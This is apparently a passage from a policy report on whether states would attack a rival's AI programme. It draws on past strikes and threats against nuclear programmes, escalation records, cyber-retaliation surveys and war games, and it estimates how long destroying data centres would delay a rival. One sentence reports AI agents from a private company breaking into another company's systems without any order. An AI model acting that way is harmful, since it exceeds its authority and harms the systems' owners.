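In 1969, six years after Khrushchev had shown no interest in American approaches about China's nuclear plants, Soviet officials raised the subject themselves. That March Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri river, killing about thirty men. A larger battle followed two weeks later, and the two sides clashed again in August on the Xinjiang border. That month Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Richard Helms, the CIA director, told reporters that Moscow had been sounding out foreign communist parties too. In September Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with links to the KGB, suggested in a London newspaper that an attack was possible.

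China now had nuclear weapons, unlike in 1963–64. It had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and probably had a few dozen warheads, compared with the Soviet Union's thousands. Its missiles and bombers could reach only part of the Soviet Union.

Most Soviet records of the discussions remain closed. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted a massive nuclear attack to end the Chinese threat for good. In his account, General Nikolai Ogarkov objected that a few bombs would not defeat so large a country and that the Soviet Union would face an endless war. Shevchenko says the disagreement left the leadership unable to decide for months. He was not present, so his account is much weaker evidence than the American minutes of 1964. The reasoning he attributes to Ogarkov is at least plausible, and it closely resembles what the Harmon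 committee had said about bombing the Soviet Union.

Washington did not encourage an attack. President Nixon told his advisers in August that it would be against American interests for China to be "smashed" in a war with the Soviet Union. In early September a senior State Department official said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned if the quarrel became a major war. Soviet leaders therefore had to consider that an attack might push their two main rivals together.

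The hints may have been meant to frighten China into negotiating, since a government planning a surprise attack would be unlikely to advertise it in a London newspaper. If so, they had some success. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, met his Chinese counterpart Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport on 11 September, and border talks opened in October. China's leaders were alarmed enough to leave the capital that month and put their forces on alert. Davydov's question is consistent with both a bluff and a real plan, because a government preparing to attack might well want to know in advance what the United States would do.

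The episode is poor evidence that China's bombs protected it. The bombs had not stopped Soviet officials from threatening an attack, and without the Soviet files nobody can say how much a few Chinese warheads mattered to Soviet leaders compared with the prospect of a long land war. The episode is better evidence that a great power can threaten a rival's nuclear plants, then accept talks and not attack.

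### North Korea, 1994

The crisis over North Korea began when international inspectors found irregularities at its nuclear plants and the country announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1994 it started removing about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon, which contained enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs. South Korea had considered raiding the site as early as 1991, according to Fuhrmann. William Perry, the American defence secretary, now had the Pentagon prepare a strike with precision weapons. He and Ashton Carter, then one of his assistant secretaries, later wrote that they had been confident they could destroy the plant without spreading radiation.

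They were much less confident about what would follow. North Korea had thousands of guns near the border, many of them within range of Seoul. That May, military leaders told President Clinton that about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops would be killed or wounded in the first 90 days of a war. The figures left out civilians. General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in South Korea, thought a full war could kill a million people.

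A strike on Yongbyon would not necessarily have started that war. But even a one-in-ten chance of war meant about 54,000 expected military casualties, for a raid that might itself have killed few people. When the target can retaliate heavily, most of the expected harm from a small strike comes from the target's possible response.

Perry did not recommend the strike. He preferred economic sanctions and reinforcements in case of war. Sanctions were also risky, because North Korea had said it would treat them as an act of war. Fuhrmann quotes Perry as saying that officials "were prepared to risk a war" to stop the programme. They were apparently more willing to risk a war that North Korea would have to start than to bomb the reactor and risk retaliation.

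On 16 June Clinton was meeting his advisers about the reinforcements when the former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, had offered to freeze the programme and let inspectors stay. In October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea shut down the reactor in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors less suited to making bombs. Kim Young-sam, South Korea's president at the time, later said he had told Clinton that he would not take part in a war. Since Clinton never had to decide on the strike, it is impossible to know whether that objection would have stopped him.

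The agreement kept the Yongbyon reactor idle for about eight years, longer than the delay Rowen had hoped to gain by bombing China. It collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. A strike in 1994 could also have left North Korea with the material for a bomb. American intelligence thought the country might already have separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs, and nobody knew where to find it.

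### Which reasons the records support

| Reason for restraint | Soviet Union, 1945–54 | China, 1963–64 | China, 1969 | North Korea, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | Strong, above all for Western Europe | Moderate | Plausible, from a second-hand account | Very strong |
| Doubt that an attack would work | Strong | Strong | Plausible, from the same account | Weak for the reactor, strong for hidden plutonium |
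| Moral objection | Strong | Little recorded | None known | Little recorded |
| Lack of outside support | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| Belief that the rival could be deterred | Moderate | Strong under Johnson, weak under Kennedy | None known | Weak |

In every case leaders feared retaliation, mostly by conventional forces, and much of it would have fallen on their allies. The Soviet army could reach Paris long before Soviet bombers could do much harm to the United States, and North Korean guns threatened Seoul. These cases make it harder to accept Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that the prospect of retaliation does not deter attacks on nuclear programmes.

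Doubt that an attack would succeed is almost as common, and it made the expected retaliation harder to accept. American leaders might have borne heavy losses to remove a threat for good, but the Harmon committee told them that the Soviet Union would go on fighting, and Robert Johnson said that China would rebuild. The third and fourth premises are therefore connected, because leaders judge whether they can bear retaliation partly by what they expect to gain.

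Americans objected most clearly on moral grounds in the Soviet case, where they were discussing the deaths of millions. When officials considered a raid on a few Chinese plants, they talked more about precedent and world opinion. An attack on a data centre that killed few people would probably meet this second, weaker kind of objection.

The belief that a rival can be deterred makes waiting look better, while the other four reasons make attacking look worse. Robert Johnson disputed the first premise, that the programme gravely threatened the United States. Kennedy accepted that premise and still found no attack he was willing to order. His successor's advisers faced the same practical difficulties, but they also had grounds for thinking they could live with a nuclear-armed China. Kennedy was assassinated eleven months before the Chinese test, so the record can't show whether practical difficulties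 would have restrained him for another year.

### How close the decisions were

These cases also give some support to people who expect attacks. McGeorge Bundy later described the discussions about China as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". But Burr and Richelson found records of requests for military plans, a joint planning group with Taiwan and a failed attempt to fly a spy plane over Baotou to check whether the supposed reactor was running. A month before China's test, President Johnson approved an approach to Moscow that could have led to a joint attack. If Khrushchev or his ambassador had shown interest, the main obstacle that RAND identifies would have disappeared.

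Still, armed forces plan many attacks that no leader intends to order. No president is known to have approved a strike in the three American cases, and the Soviet case is too poorly documented to judge. The case of China in 1963–64 probably came closest to a deliberate decision to attack, and even then Washington wanted another great power to share the responsibility. In an AI race between the United States and China, neither would have an obvious partner of that size.

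A more serious objection is that leaders who trusted deterrence against nuclear weapons might not trust it against superintelligence. Robert Johnson argued that China would be cautious even after it had the bomb, because the United States would still be able to destroy it. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to neutralise its own weapons would expect to be the weaker side. Khrushchev's argument that new nuclear powers become more restrained would also fail in that case, because they have reason for restraint only while others can still hurt them. Neither argument helps if the government fears that the rival will lose control of its system, since a threat to punish the rival's leaders would not restrain the system.

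Leaders have held beliefs almost as bleak before without attacking. NSC-68 described the Soviet Union as a fanatical enemy that wanted to rule the world, and Kennedy thought Mao would accept hundreds of millions of deaths. In both cases, American officials expected to be in much greater danger later. They were also far better placed to attack than any government would be against the United States or China today. In 1953 the American nuclear stockpile was about twenty times the size that officials had estimated for the Soviet Union a year earlier, whereas China now has hundreds of warheads and the United States has thousands. A government that considered attacking out of fear of a rival's superintelligence would therefore face a threat of retaliation much worse than the one that restrained Truman and Eisenhower.

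The possible attacker's position also differs. In all four cases the state considering an attack was the stronger one, so it could hold back and still keep much of its lead for years. A state losing an AI race would have no lead to keep, and might accept risks that Eisenhower refused. The nearest precedent is probably the Soviet Union during the Strategic Defense Initiative, when Soviet leaders feared that a rival with comparable nuclear forces would make theirs useless, though they had years to develop a response.

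## Whether strikes lead to wider war

Governments that considered attacking a rival's weapons programme and held back almost always did so partly because they feared a wider war. States that did attack usually suffered less than those governments had feared. But they had mostly picked weaker targets, so their experience is less reassuring about attacks on stronger rivals.

A conflict *escalates* when, after the first attack, it becomes more violent, spreads to a wider area or draws in more participants. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) draws on a RAND definition in which an action escalates a conflict when it "crosses thresholds considered significant by one or more of the participants". An attacker can therefore escalate a conflict unintentionally, by crossing a threshold that only the other side considers significant.

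A strike raises three separate questions: whether the target retaliates, whether the fighting grows, and whether it comes close to nuclear use. In June 2025, for example, Iran retaliated by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, but it gave notice first and the fighting stopped a day later.

| Strike | Target's means of retaliation | Response | Did the fighting grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies on Vemork, 1942–44 | An occupying army | Executed captured engineers, guarded the plant more heavily | No visible effect on a world war |
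| Iran and Iraq on each other's reactors, 1980–88 | Armies, aircraft and missiles already in use | Went on fighting | Yes, mostly for other reasons |
| Israel on Osirak, 1981 | A large army busy fighting Iran | No attack on Israel, a bigger secret programme | No |
| United States and allies on Iraq, 1991 | Missiles and a large army | Fired missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia | Israel stayed out, and the war ended within weeks |
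| United States on Iraq, 1993 and 1998 | Weakened air defences | After 1998, kept inspectors out and fired at patrolling aircraft | Low-level clashes until 2003 |
| Israel on Syria, 2007 | Missiles able to reach Israeli cities | None | No |
| Sabotage of Iran's programme, 2009–21 | Missiles, allied militias and hackers | Cyberattacks, later more enrichment | Not into open war at the time |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Missiles and drones, with weakened allies | Heavy fire at Israel, a token attack on an American base | Ended after 12 days |
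| United States and Israel on Iran, 2026 | Missiles, drones, Hezbollah and the Strait of Hormuz | Attacks across 13 countries, strait closed | Yes, and still unsettled in December |

Most of Iran's response to the sabotage came later and hit other targets. In 2012 hackers wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and others began flooding American banks' websites with traffic. Most experts blame Iran for both. A leaked National Security Agency document from 2013 described the attacks on the banks as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear sector. A government that sees no immediate response to its sabotage may therefore still face retaliation later or elsewhere.

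None of the targets in the table had nuclear weapons, so the table can help answer the first two questions but provides little evidence on the third.

### Why mild responses are a poor guide

Iraq in 1981 had committed most of its forces to the war with Iran and shared no border with Israel. Syria in 2007 could have fired missiles at Israeli cities but would probably have lost the war that followed, and Israel's silence about the strike gave Syria a way to avoid that war. Both governments had good reasons not to retaliate, but those reasons would not apply to a country that could do the attacker as much harm as it had suffered.

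Attackers also choose targets partly by how much retaliation they expect. The United States didn't bomb Yongbyon in 1994, so nobody knows how North Korea would have responded. In most of the strikes that took place, the attacker expected retaliation it could easily withstand, so the results make striking look safer than it would be against an average target.

Iran's two wars show that responses can vary widely even when the target is the same. Iran had fewer weapons and weaker allies in February 2026 than in June 2025, yet it fought much harder. The most likely explanation is that the second attack seemed to pose a greater threat to the government's survival. In 2025 the government could expect to survive if it held back, but in 2026 the attackers killed its leader on the first day and called for new leadership, so it had little to gain from restraint. A government that believed its survival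 depended on its AI programme might respond to losing the programme more like Iran did in 2026.

The 2026 war also kept growing after its first ceasefires, gaining new kinds of target and new participants five months after it began. Outlook India's *Iran Retaliates After US Strikes, Targets American Bases Across Gulf* reports that President Trump doubted in July that the latest exchange would become a full-scale war. National Herald's *Ceasefire hangs by a thread as US and Iran exchange fresh attacks* reports that American strikes in that exchange appeared to hit Iranian bridges for the first time since April. Later that month the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, struck Saudi oil tankers, according to *US-Iran war escalates as Tehran vows 'eye for an eye'* (Hilotin, Vasundharadevi and Borbon, 2026).

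### Conventional attacks on nuclear-armed states

States have attacked nuclear-armed rivals with conventional weapons several times since 1999. None was meant to stop a weapons programme, but these attacks are the closest available evidence on how a nuclear power reacts when another state attacks its territory or forces.

In the spring of 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers posing as militants occupied mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. The posts overlooked the road that supplied Indian troops further north. India responded with infantry, artillery and air strikes, and the fighting killed more than 500 Indian soldiers and at least several hundred Pakistanis. But India ordered its forces not to cross the dividing line, although this made the posts harder to retake. Pakistan denied that its soldiers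 were there, so it could hardly send its air force to defend them. In July its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, agreed in Washington to withdraw. Bruce Riedel, a White House aide at the time, later wrote that American intelligence had seen signs that Pakistan was readying nuclear weapons, which Pakistani officials deny.

India struck deeper into Pakistan in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India hit nine sites on 7 May, some of them in Punjab, Pakistan's most important province. It said that the sites belonged to militant groups, that it had avoided Pakistani military facilities and that it did not want to escalate. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft that night, and both sides then used drones and artillery. By 10 May they were firing missiles at each other's air bases, including one near Islamabad, close to the headquarters of the organisation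 that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan indicated that the body controlling those weapons would meet, but its defence minister then denied that any meeting was planned.

A ceasefire followed the same day. American officials had been calling both governments, although India says the two armies agreed to it between themselves. Each government could also tell its public that it had won. These factors plausibly explain why the fighting stopped, but they do not show that it would still have stopped a few days later, after more losses. The strikes had escalated from alleged militant camps to major air bases in under four days.

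On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked long-range bombers that were part of Russia's nuclear forces. Its security service had hidden 117 drones in lorries and driven them close to several air bases, including one in Siberia. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials thought it had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten of them. Under its published doctrine, Russia may use nuclear weapons after an attack on critical sites whose loss would disrupt its nuclear response. Instead it launched large missile and drone raids on Ukrainian cities, which it called retaliation, although it had been making similar raids for years.

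Russia had good reasons not to treat the raid as an attempt to disarm it. Ukraine wanted to stop the bombers from firing conventional missiles at its cities, and Russia knew that. Most of Russia's nuclear warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines, which the drones did not hit. A nuclear response would also have alarmed China and India, whose trade Russia depended on, and might have brought NATO into the war. Outsiders cannot tell which of these considerations mattered most.

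Nuclear powers have also shown restraint in other cases. In April 2024 Iran fired about 300 drones and missiles at Israel, and Israel replied with a small strike near Isfahan. There have been perhaps ten such episodes, starting with the Soviet–Chinese border clashes of 1969 and depending on how one divides them, and none led to nuclear use. That is encouraging, but ten cases are too few to establish that the risk is small. If each carried a 26 percent chance of nuclear use, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of getting through all ten without it. The true risk is probably far lower, but the reasons for thinking so have to come from how leaders behave.

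The attackers had also tried to keep their attacks below the level they expected to provoke a nuclear response. In each case the victim kept its main forces and could recover what it had lost. An attack on an AI programme would also leave the victim's nuclear weapons intact, so the victim would face no immediate pressure to use them before losing them. That pressure would arise later if the victim expected the attacker to finish its own superintelligence and then neutralise those weapons.

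### Whether a data centre is a comparable target

India's first targets in 2025 were sites that Pakistan said were not military, and Ukraine's were bombers that Russia was already using in the war. A large data centre might be training a model for future use while also running a bank's payments and an army's logistics. If it were attacked, its owner would have to guess which of these the attacker meant to stop.

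On 1 March 2026, the day after the war with Iran began, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that several large banks and a ride-hailing company had outages. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it worked for the American military. Amazon declined to comment. An American military contractor said that classified work stays in the United States, though some contractors' data might have been at the sites. The data centres were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

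The United States was already bombing Iran, so we can't tell from this case whether it would have gone to war over the data centres. The case does show that the attacker, the owner and outside experts may describe the same building differently. That disagreement would be more dangerous between nuclear powers, because the target could mistake a strike meant to delay an AI model for the start of a campaign against its armed forces.

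Delaney thinks an attack on AI infrastructure in general may seem more escalatory than the attacker intended, because that infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power. He suggests that anyone who prefers sabotage to an unchecked race should want data centres in remote places, away from critical civilian and military systems, where an attack would be less deadly and its purpose clearer. Remote sites would also make attacking more tempting, which is presumably why a government trying to win the race would do the opposite.

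The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said that the "extreme circumstances" in which the United States might consider using nuclear weapons could include significant non-nuclear attacks on civilian infrastructure. It did not say that any particular attack would lead to a nuclear response, and a raid on a single data centre would surely not be significant enough. An attack on dozens of data centres and the power stations that supply them would come closer. The number of targets may therefore affect the risk of escalation as much as the kind of target.

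### Cyberattacks, surveys and war games

Most people who expect attacks on AI programmes think they would begin with hacking, so it matters whether states retaliate less after cyberattacks than after physical ones. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this with a survey experiment, which they described for Good Authority, a political science site, and they developed the argument in a 2019 journal article. They recruited almost 1,100 Americans through an online labour market and had each read about an attack on important American infrastructure. *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider 2018) describes the nine scenarios, in which an enemy attacked a power plant by cyber, conventional or nuclear means, causing economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout.

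When an attack killed thousands of people, 42 percent of respondents supported retaliatory air strikes if it was a cyberattack, 55 percent if it was conventional and 62 percent if it was nuclear. The harm was the same, so the means of attack seems to matter in itself. The size of the difference is quite uncertain, however. If the sample was split evenly, each figure rests on only about 120 people, and the 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks has a margin of error of about 12 points.

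Even at the lowest figure, two in five respondents would have supported bombing another country over a cyberattack, which is enough support for a president who already wanted to retaliate. Kreps and Schneider suggest that some people may have been unable to imagine a cyberattack that killed thousands, since none had happened. If so, people might be less restrained after the first such attack.

Other research points towards restraint. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a war game in which the players representing China's leaders preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby diplomatically. In a related survey of 800 people, about 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent chose a more aggressive response. The article also cites two statistical studies of real cyber operations that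 found no sign of escalation in response.

Later experiments in *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023), however, found strong support for retaliation whatever the scale of the attack. The experiments varied the means of an attack, its effects, how certain the victim was of who did it and how long it took to find out. The last two, which determine how covert an attack is, mattered most. On this evidence, a saboteur can't count on avoiding retaliation by keeping the damage small.

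In a 2026 experiment by Sukin and Hedgecock, 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, read about an attack in Somalia that had killed or wounded four American soldiers and eight civilians. Depending on the version, the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran or an insurgent group with no stated sponsor, and it used either armed force or a cyberattack. Attacks that were easier to deny made the cadets more likely to escalate, but they chose less intense responses.

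Some of this result may come from how the study counts escalation. Answering a cyberattack with armed force counts as escalation, and so does answering a proxy's attack by hitting its sponsor. An armed attack by Iran's own army is already at the top of both measures, so a response can hardly rank higher on either. The finding about intensity is more useful here. It suggests that sabotage of an AI programme would often provoke a slightly harsher response, but rarely a war.

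In Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer's *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), 580 players took part in a war game that combined cyber operations with nuclear weapons. Players who feared that their own nuclear systems could be hacked did not rush to use the weapons. The greater danger came from players' overconfidence in their own hacking tools, which encouraged some players to attack the other side's nuclear forces more aggressively. A government with a strong AI lead might well have that kind of confidence.

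All of these studies are a limited guide to what a president or party leader would do. Survey respondents lose nothing if they choose badly, and most of them were American. Cadets are more hawkish than civilians, and they were choosing a response to Iran, which has no nuclear weapons. Sukin and Hedgecock picked Iran partly because they thought a more powerful attacker would bias the answers towards milder retaliation. If they are right, a great power that sabotaged a rival might face milder retaliation, but the experiment did not test this assumption.

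The evidence from real operations also has a gap. A paper from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, accepts that cyber campaigns have rarely escalated in ordinary competition but finds no evidence that this holds in a military crisis. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, likewise treat the stability of cyber conflict as dependent on circumstances and able to give way to war. An attack on a project close to superintelligence would probably come during a severe crisis, or start one, so the record of the past twenty years is weakest as evidence about that kind of attack.

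### Whether small attacks give time to bargain

Supporters of graduated attacks think a state could stop its rival without a war by starting small. In Delaney's account, China would begin with hacking and minor sabotage rather than nuclear strikes on American power stations, which would leave time to negotiate before the conflict became a war. China could also use the attacks to show its red lines to the United States, even if the two governments had never agreed on any. Because each step would have risks and drawbacks for China, taking it would be more convincing than another diplomatic warning.

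Some evidence supports this argument. A review by the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, summarises findings that cyber operations have tended to let great powers leave confrontations without using their armed forces. In Iran, sabotage came five years before an agreement that worked while both sides kept to it. India and Pakistan stopped fighting in 2025 after several rounds of attacks, which roughly fits the argument, though by then they were much closer to open war than its supporters would want.

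The main difficulty is that the safest attacks are also the worst at sending a message. Schneider reports that war games provide no evidence that cyber operations work as signals, partly because the victim finds it hard to link the action to its effect. An attacker who secretly corrupts a training run may delay the rival, but the rival learns nothing about a red line. To send a message, the attacker has to reveal who it is and what would make the attacks stop, which gives up much of the protection of secrecy.

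Sukin and Hedgecock point out that if the victim does nothing, the attacker learns that small attacks go unpunished. If the victim replies in kind, it may do too little damage to make the attacker stop, so it has a reason to strike back slightly harder. The attacker then faces the same choice, and both governments may end up well beyond where they meant to stop, even though each reply looked modest at the time.

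Michael Mazarr, a RAND analyst who wrote an earlier critique of MAIM with Rehman, thinks misjudgement is the greater danger. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that there is no obvious point at which to attack, so each side would watch the other's AI work with something close to paranoia. The result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". His argument is strongest for a fast AI race, but he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, which would give leaders more time to correct mistakes.

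A state whose networks are hacked might also wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces are under attack, according to *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*. It could mistake spying for the start of an attack, or malicious software could spread by accident from ordinary military systems to nuclear ones. It might also blame a rival for something a third party had done. AI agents could be that third party, since agents built by a private company have already broken into another company's systems without any government ordering it.

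Fear of losing the race could further shorten the time for bargaining. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, warns that a state that thinks its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first". Such a state might skip the milder early steps because it doubted there was time for them. The supporters' argument depends on the attacker being alarmed enough to act but calm enough to wait for an answer, and it may not stay both for long.

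Even a low risk of wider war adds up over repeated attacks. If each act of sabotage had an independent 5 percent chance of setting off a wider war, ten of them would carry a risk of about 40 percent. A campaign of small attacks could therefore be more dangerous than one larger attack, provided the larger one made further attacks unnecessary. In practice the risk would change over time, and might fall as the two sides learned each other's limits or rise as anger and suspicion grew.

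Much would depend on what the attacker did with its own AI programme. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American work while speeding up its own. But a China frightened enough to attack might also accept limits on itself in return for an American slowdown, which would give Washington a reason to negotiate. The offer would have to include a way to verify China's compliance. Otherwise, American leaders could reasonably suspect the sabotage was meant to help China win.

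## Detecting and damaging an AI programme

To gain anything by attacking an AI programme, a government would have to find the right target in time and do lasting damage. Israel had to do the same at Osirak, but its target was a single reactor. An AI programme's buildings are bigger and easier to find than most nuclear plants, though the software they produce is easy to copy.

### What an attack can destroy

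The hardware is the vulnerable part of an AI programme. *AI data centers*, by the AI-trends research group Epoch AI, describes warehouses of specialised chips that use as much power as small cities. The largest have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. Each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion, largely because of the chips, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times. Few companies could supply replacement chips, and Nvidia's provide more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's count.

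A trained model is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Its developer can keep copies in several places, so destroying one building destroys the model only if every copy is there. Iran could move its enriched uranium before an attack but could not copy it. Training methods would also survive, because the staff know them and rivals have published many of them.

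| | Nuclear programme | AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Main buildings | Reactor or centrifuge halls | Data centres and their power supply |
| Going underground | Possible, as at Fordow | Difficult, because of size and heat |
| Slow to replace | Reactors, centrifuges | Advanced chips, large power connections |
| Product | Material the owner can move but not copy | Models the owner can copy |
| Other uses of the site | Electricity, research | Banking, business software, military work |

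Copies of a model that survive a strike are much less useful without chips to run them. If AI systems were doing the research, destroying half the chips would roughly halve the number of systems at work, whereas physicists can keep working after a reactor is bombed. This is a good reason to expect an AI programme to be more vulnerable than a nuclear one, but it applies mainly at a late stage, when AI has taken over much of the work.

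A rival that feared falling behind might do better to steal a model than to damage the site where it was made. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A defender of MAIM, in a comment on the article, says theft is arguably a form of maiming because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft does this immediately and without damaging anything. But it would not help a government that feared loss of control, since two states would then have the dangerous system instead of one.

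### How much time an attack would buy

Suppose a programme's computing power grows *g*-fold a year and an attack destroys a share *s* of it. If growth then resumes at the old rate, the surviving share, 1 − *s*, will have grown to (1 − *s*) × *g*ᵗ after *t* years. The programme is back where it started when this equals 1, which takes

*t* = log(1/(1 − *s*)) / log *g*

years. It also stays that far behind its original schedule afterwards. If *g* is 2.5, losing half the computing power costs about 9 months, and losing nine tenths costs about 30. Each further halving of what is left adds another 9 months, so an attacker that wanted years would have to destroy nearly everything.

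The 2.5 figure comes from Epoch AI, which found that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. New purchases can grow at a different rate from the installed total, which Epoch AI estimates tripled in 2025. If purchases keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 gives the latest figure for computing capacity, a 2.6-fold rise in a year. The choice between these figures matters much less than the share destroyed.

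| Share destroyed | Delay at 2.5-fold growth | At 2.6-fold | At 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 months | 1.3 months | 1.2 months |
| 50% | 9.1 months | 8.7 months | 7.6 months |
| 90% | 30.2 months | 28.9 months | 25.2 months |

These delays may be overestimates, because the formula assumes that the flow of new chips shrinks in proportion to the damage. An attack on data centres would leave the chip factories running. If the programme still received every chip it had expected, and had somewhere to put them, it would take about 5 months to recover from losing half its capacity and about 8 months to recover from losing nine tenths. The delay would also shrink over time. At 2.5-fold growth, the programme would reach the capacity it had planned for one year after the attack 2.4 months late if it had lost half, and 4 months late if it had lost nine tenths.

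A shortage of buildings or electricity would lengthen the delay, because new chips can't run without them. A site that took nearly two years to build might take as long to replace. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years is therefore at least as important as their argument about exposed data centres. If an attack and a blockade together cut growth from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, a programme that had lost half its computing power would need 20 months to regain it, and would fall further behind its old schedule every month.

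The owner could also use computing power from elsewhere. Epoch AI says that much of the world's AI computing power is not used by the leading laboratories, and that five American companies held about 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. Washington would therefore have few owners to deal with if it wanted to reassign capacity. If a laboratory lost a fifth of a country's capacity and the government replaced it from the rest, the country would be down 20 percent, which it would regain in about 3 months if capacity grew 2.5-fold a year. The borrowed chips might be slower or poorly connected for training, and their former users would object, but a government that had just been attacked could probably overrule them.

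Better methods also get more from the same chips. If they doubled what each chip could achieve every year, effective computing power would grow 5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and losing half the chips would set the programme back about 5 months. But staff need chips to test new methods, so heavy damage might slow this progress too. Epoch AI also found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw computing power, because newer chips suit that work better. At that rate, losing half the capacity would mean a delay of between 5 and 6 months.

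Sabotage would usually destroy less than bombing. In *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If sabotage destroyed the same share of a programme's chips, the delay would be about six weeks. He thinks developers who discovered interference with a training run could return to an earlier saved version. In exercises he has watched, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but neither side ever halted the other's work. He admits that the sample is small, and the results of such exercises depend heavily on what the organisers assume sabotage can do.

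A 9-month delay could still be valuable to a state that was 6 months behind and whose own programme escaped retaliation, but it would be of little use to a state 3 years behind unless that state could use the time to negotiate a limit. An attacker would also have trouble keeping its plans up to date. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every 7 months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the largest data centre in 14 months will have four times the computing power of today's largest.

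### What happened to Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Iran's drone attacks on three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 are the best available evidence of how long data centres stay out of use after an attack. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Within days it warned customers to expect a prolonged recovery, Bloomberg reported in *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

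Amazon divides each region into "availability zones", clusters of one or more data centres, so that one zone can fail without taking down the rest. Bahrain lost a second zone in April, and the whole region went offline. On 15 September Amazon said it could not recover data kept only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Hindustan Times reported that more than 130 computing services were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi that month and 140 in Bahrain, and that Amazon had restored five in each. In late October Amazon still could not give customers access to Bahrain or parts of the Emirates, and it promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

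A few drones had put one of Amazon's cloud regions out of service for more than six months. But The Times of Israel reported in *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* that most of Amazon's customers had moved their work elsewhere before Bahrain went offline. The Emirates, which normally has strict rules about where companies keep data, let some of them send it abroad. Most of the work was therefore interrupted for far less time than the buildings were out of action. An AI developer could likewise keep copies of its models in another country, but a large training run would be harder to move than a banking app because it would need many closely linked chips at the new site.

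Iran was already at war when it attacked, and it said it hit the Bahrain site because the site worked for the American military. Fortune (2026) reports that the American military does use Amazon's services, including to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence tasks. AI may therefore have been part of the reason for the attack, but as a tool the enemy was already using.

The Revolutionary Guards gave other reasons for later attacks. They said one strike on an Amazon data centre in Bahrain was retaliation for assassinations, according to Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. In July they claimed another, in retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) checked Amazon's status page and found no confirmation of the July strike.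 Iran also claimed in April to have damaged an Oracle data centre in the Emirates, which the Emirati authorities denied, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026). None of these statements mentioned stopping anyone from building a more powerful AI system.

Iran's threats have since become broader. In October Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament, told governments and investors in the region to "give no resources to any AI or data company aiding invasions". EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that he said Iran was creating an authority to punish those who did. If Iran carried this out, it would be attacking the growth of an AI industry as well as the buildings already in use. But Ghalibaf's complaint was still about help for an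 enemy's armed forces, and Iran has no comparable AI programme that would gain from a delay.

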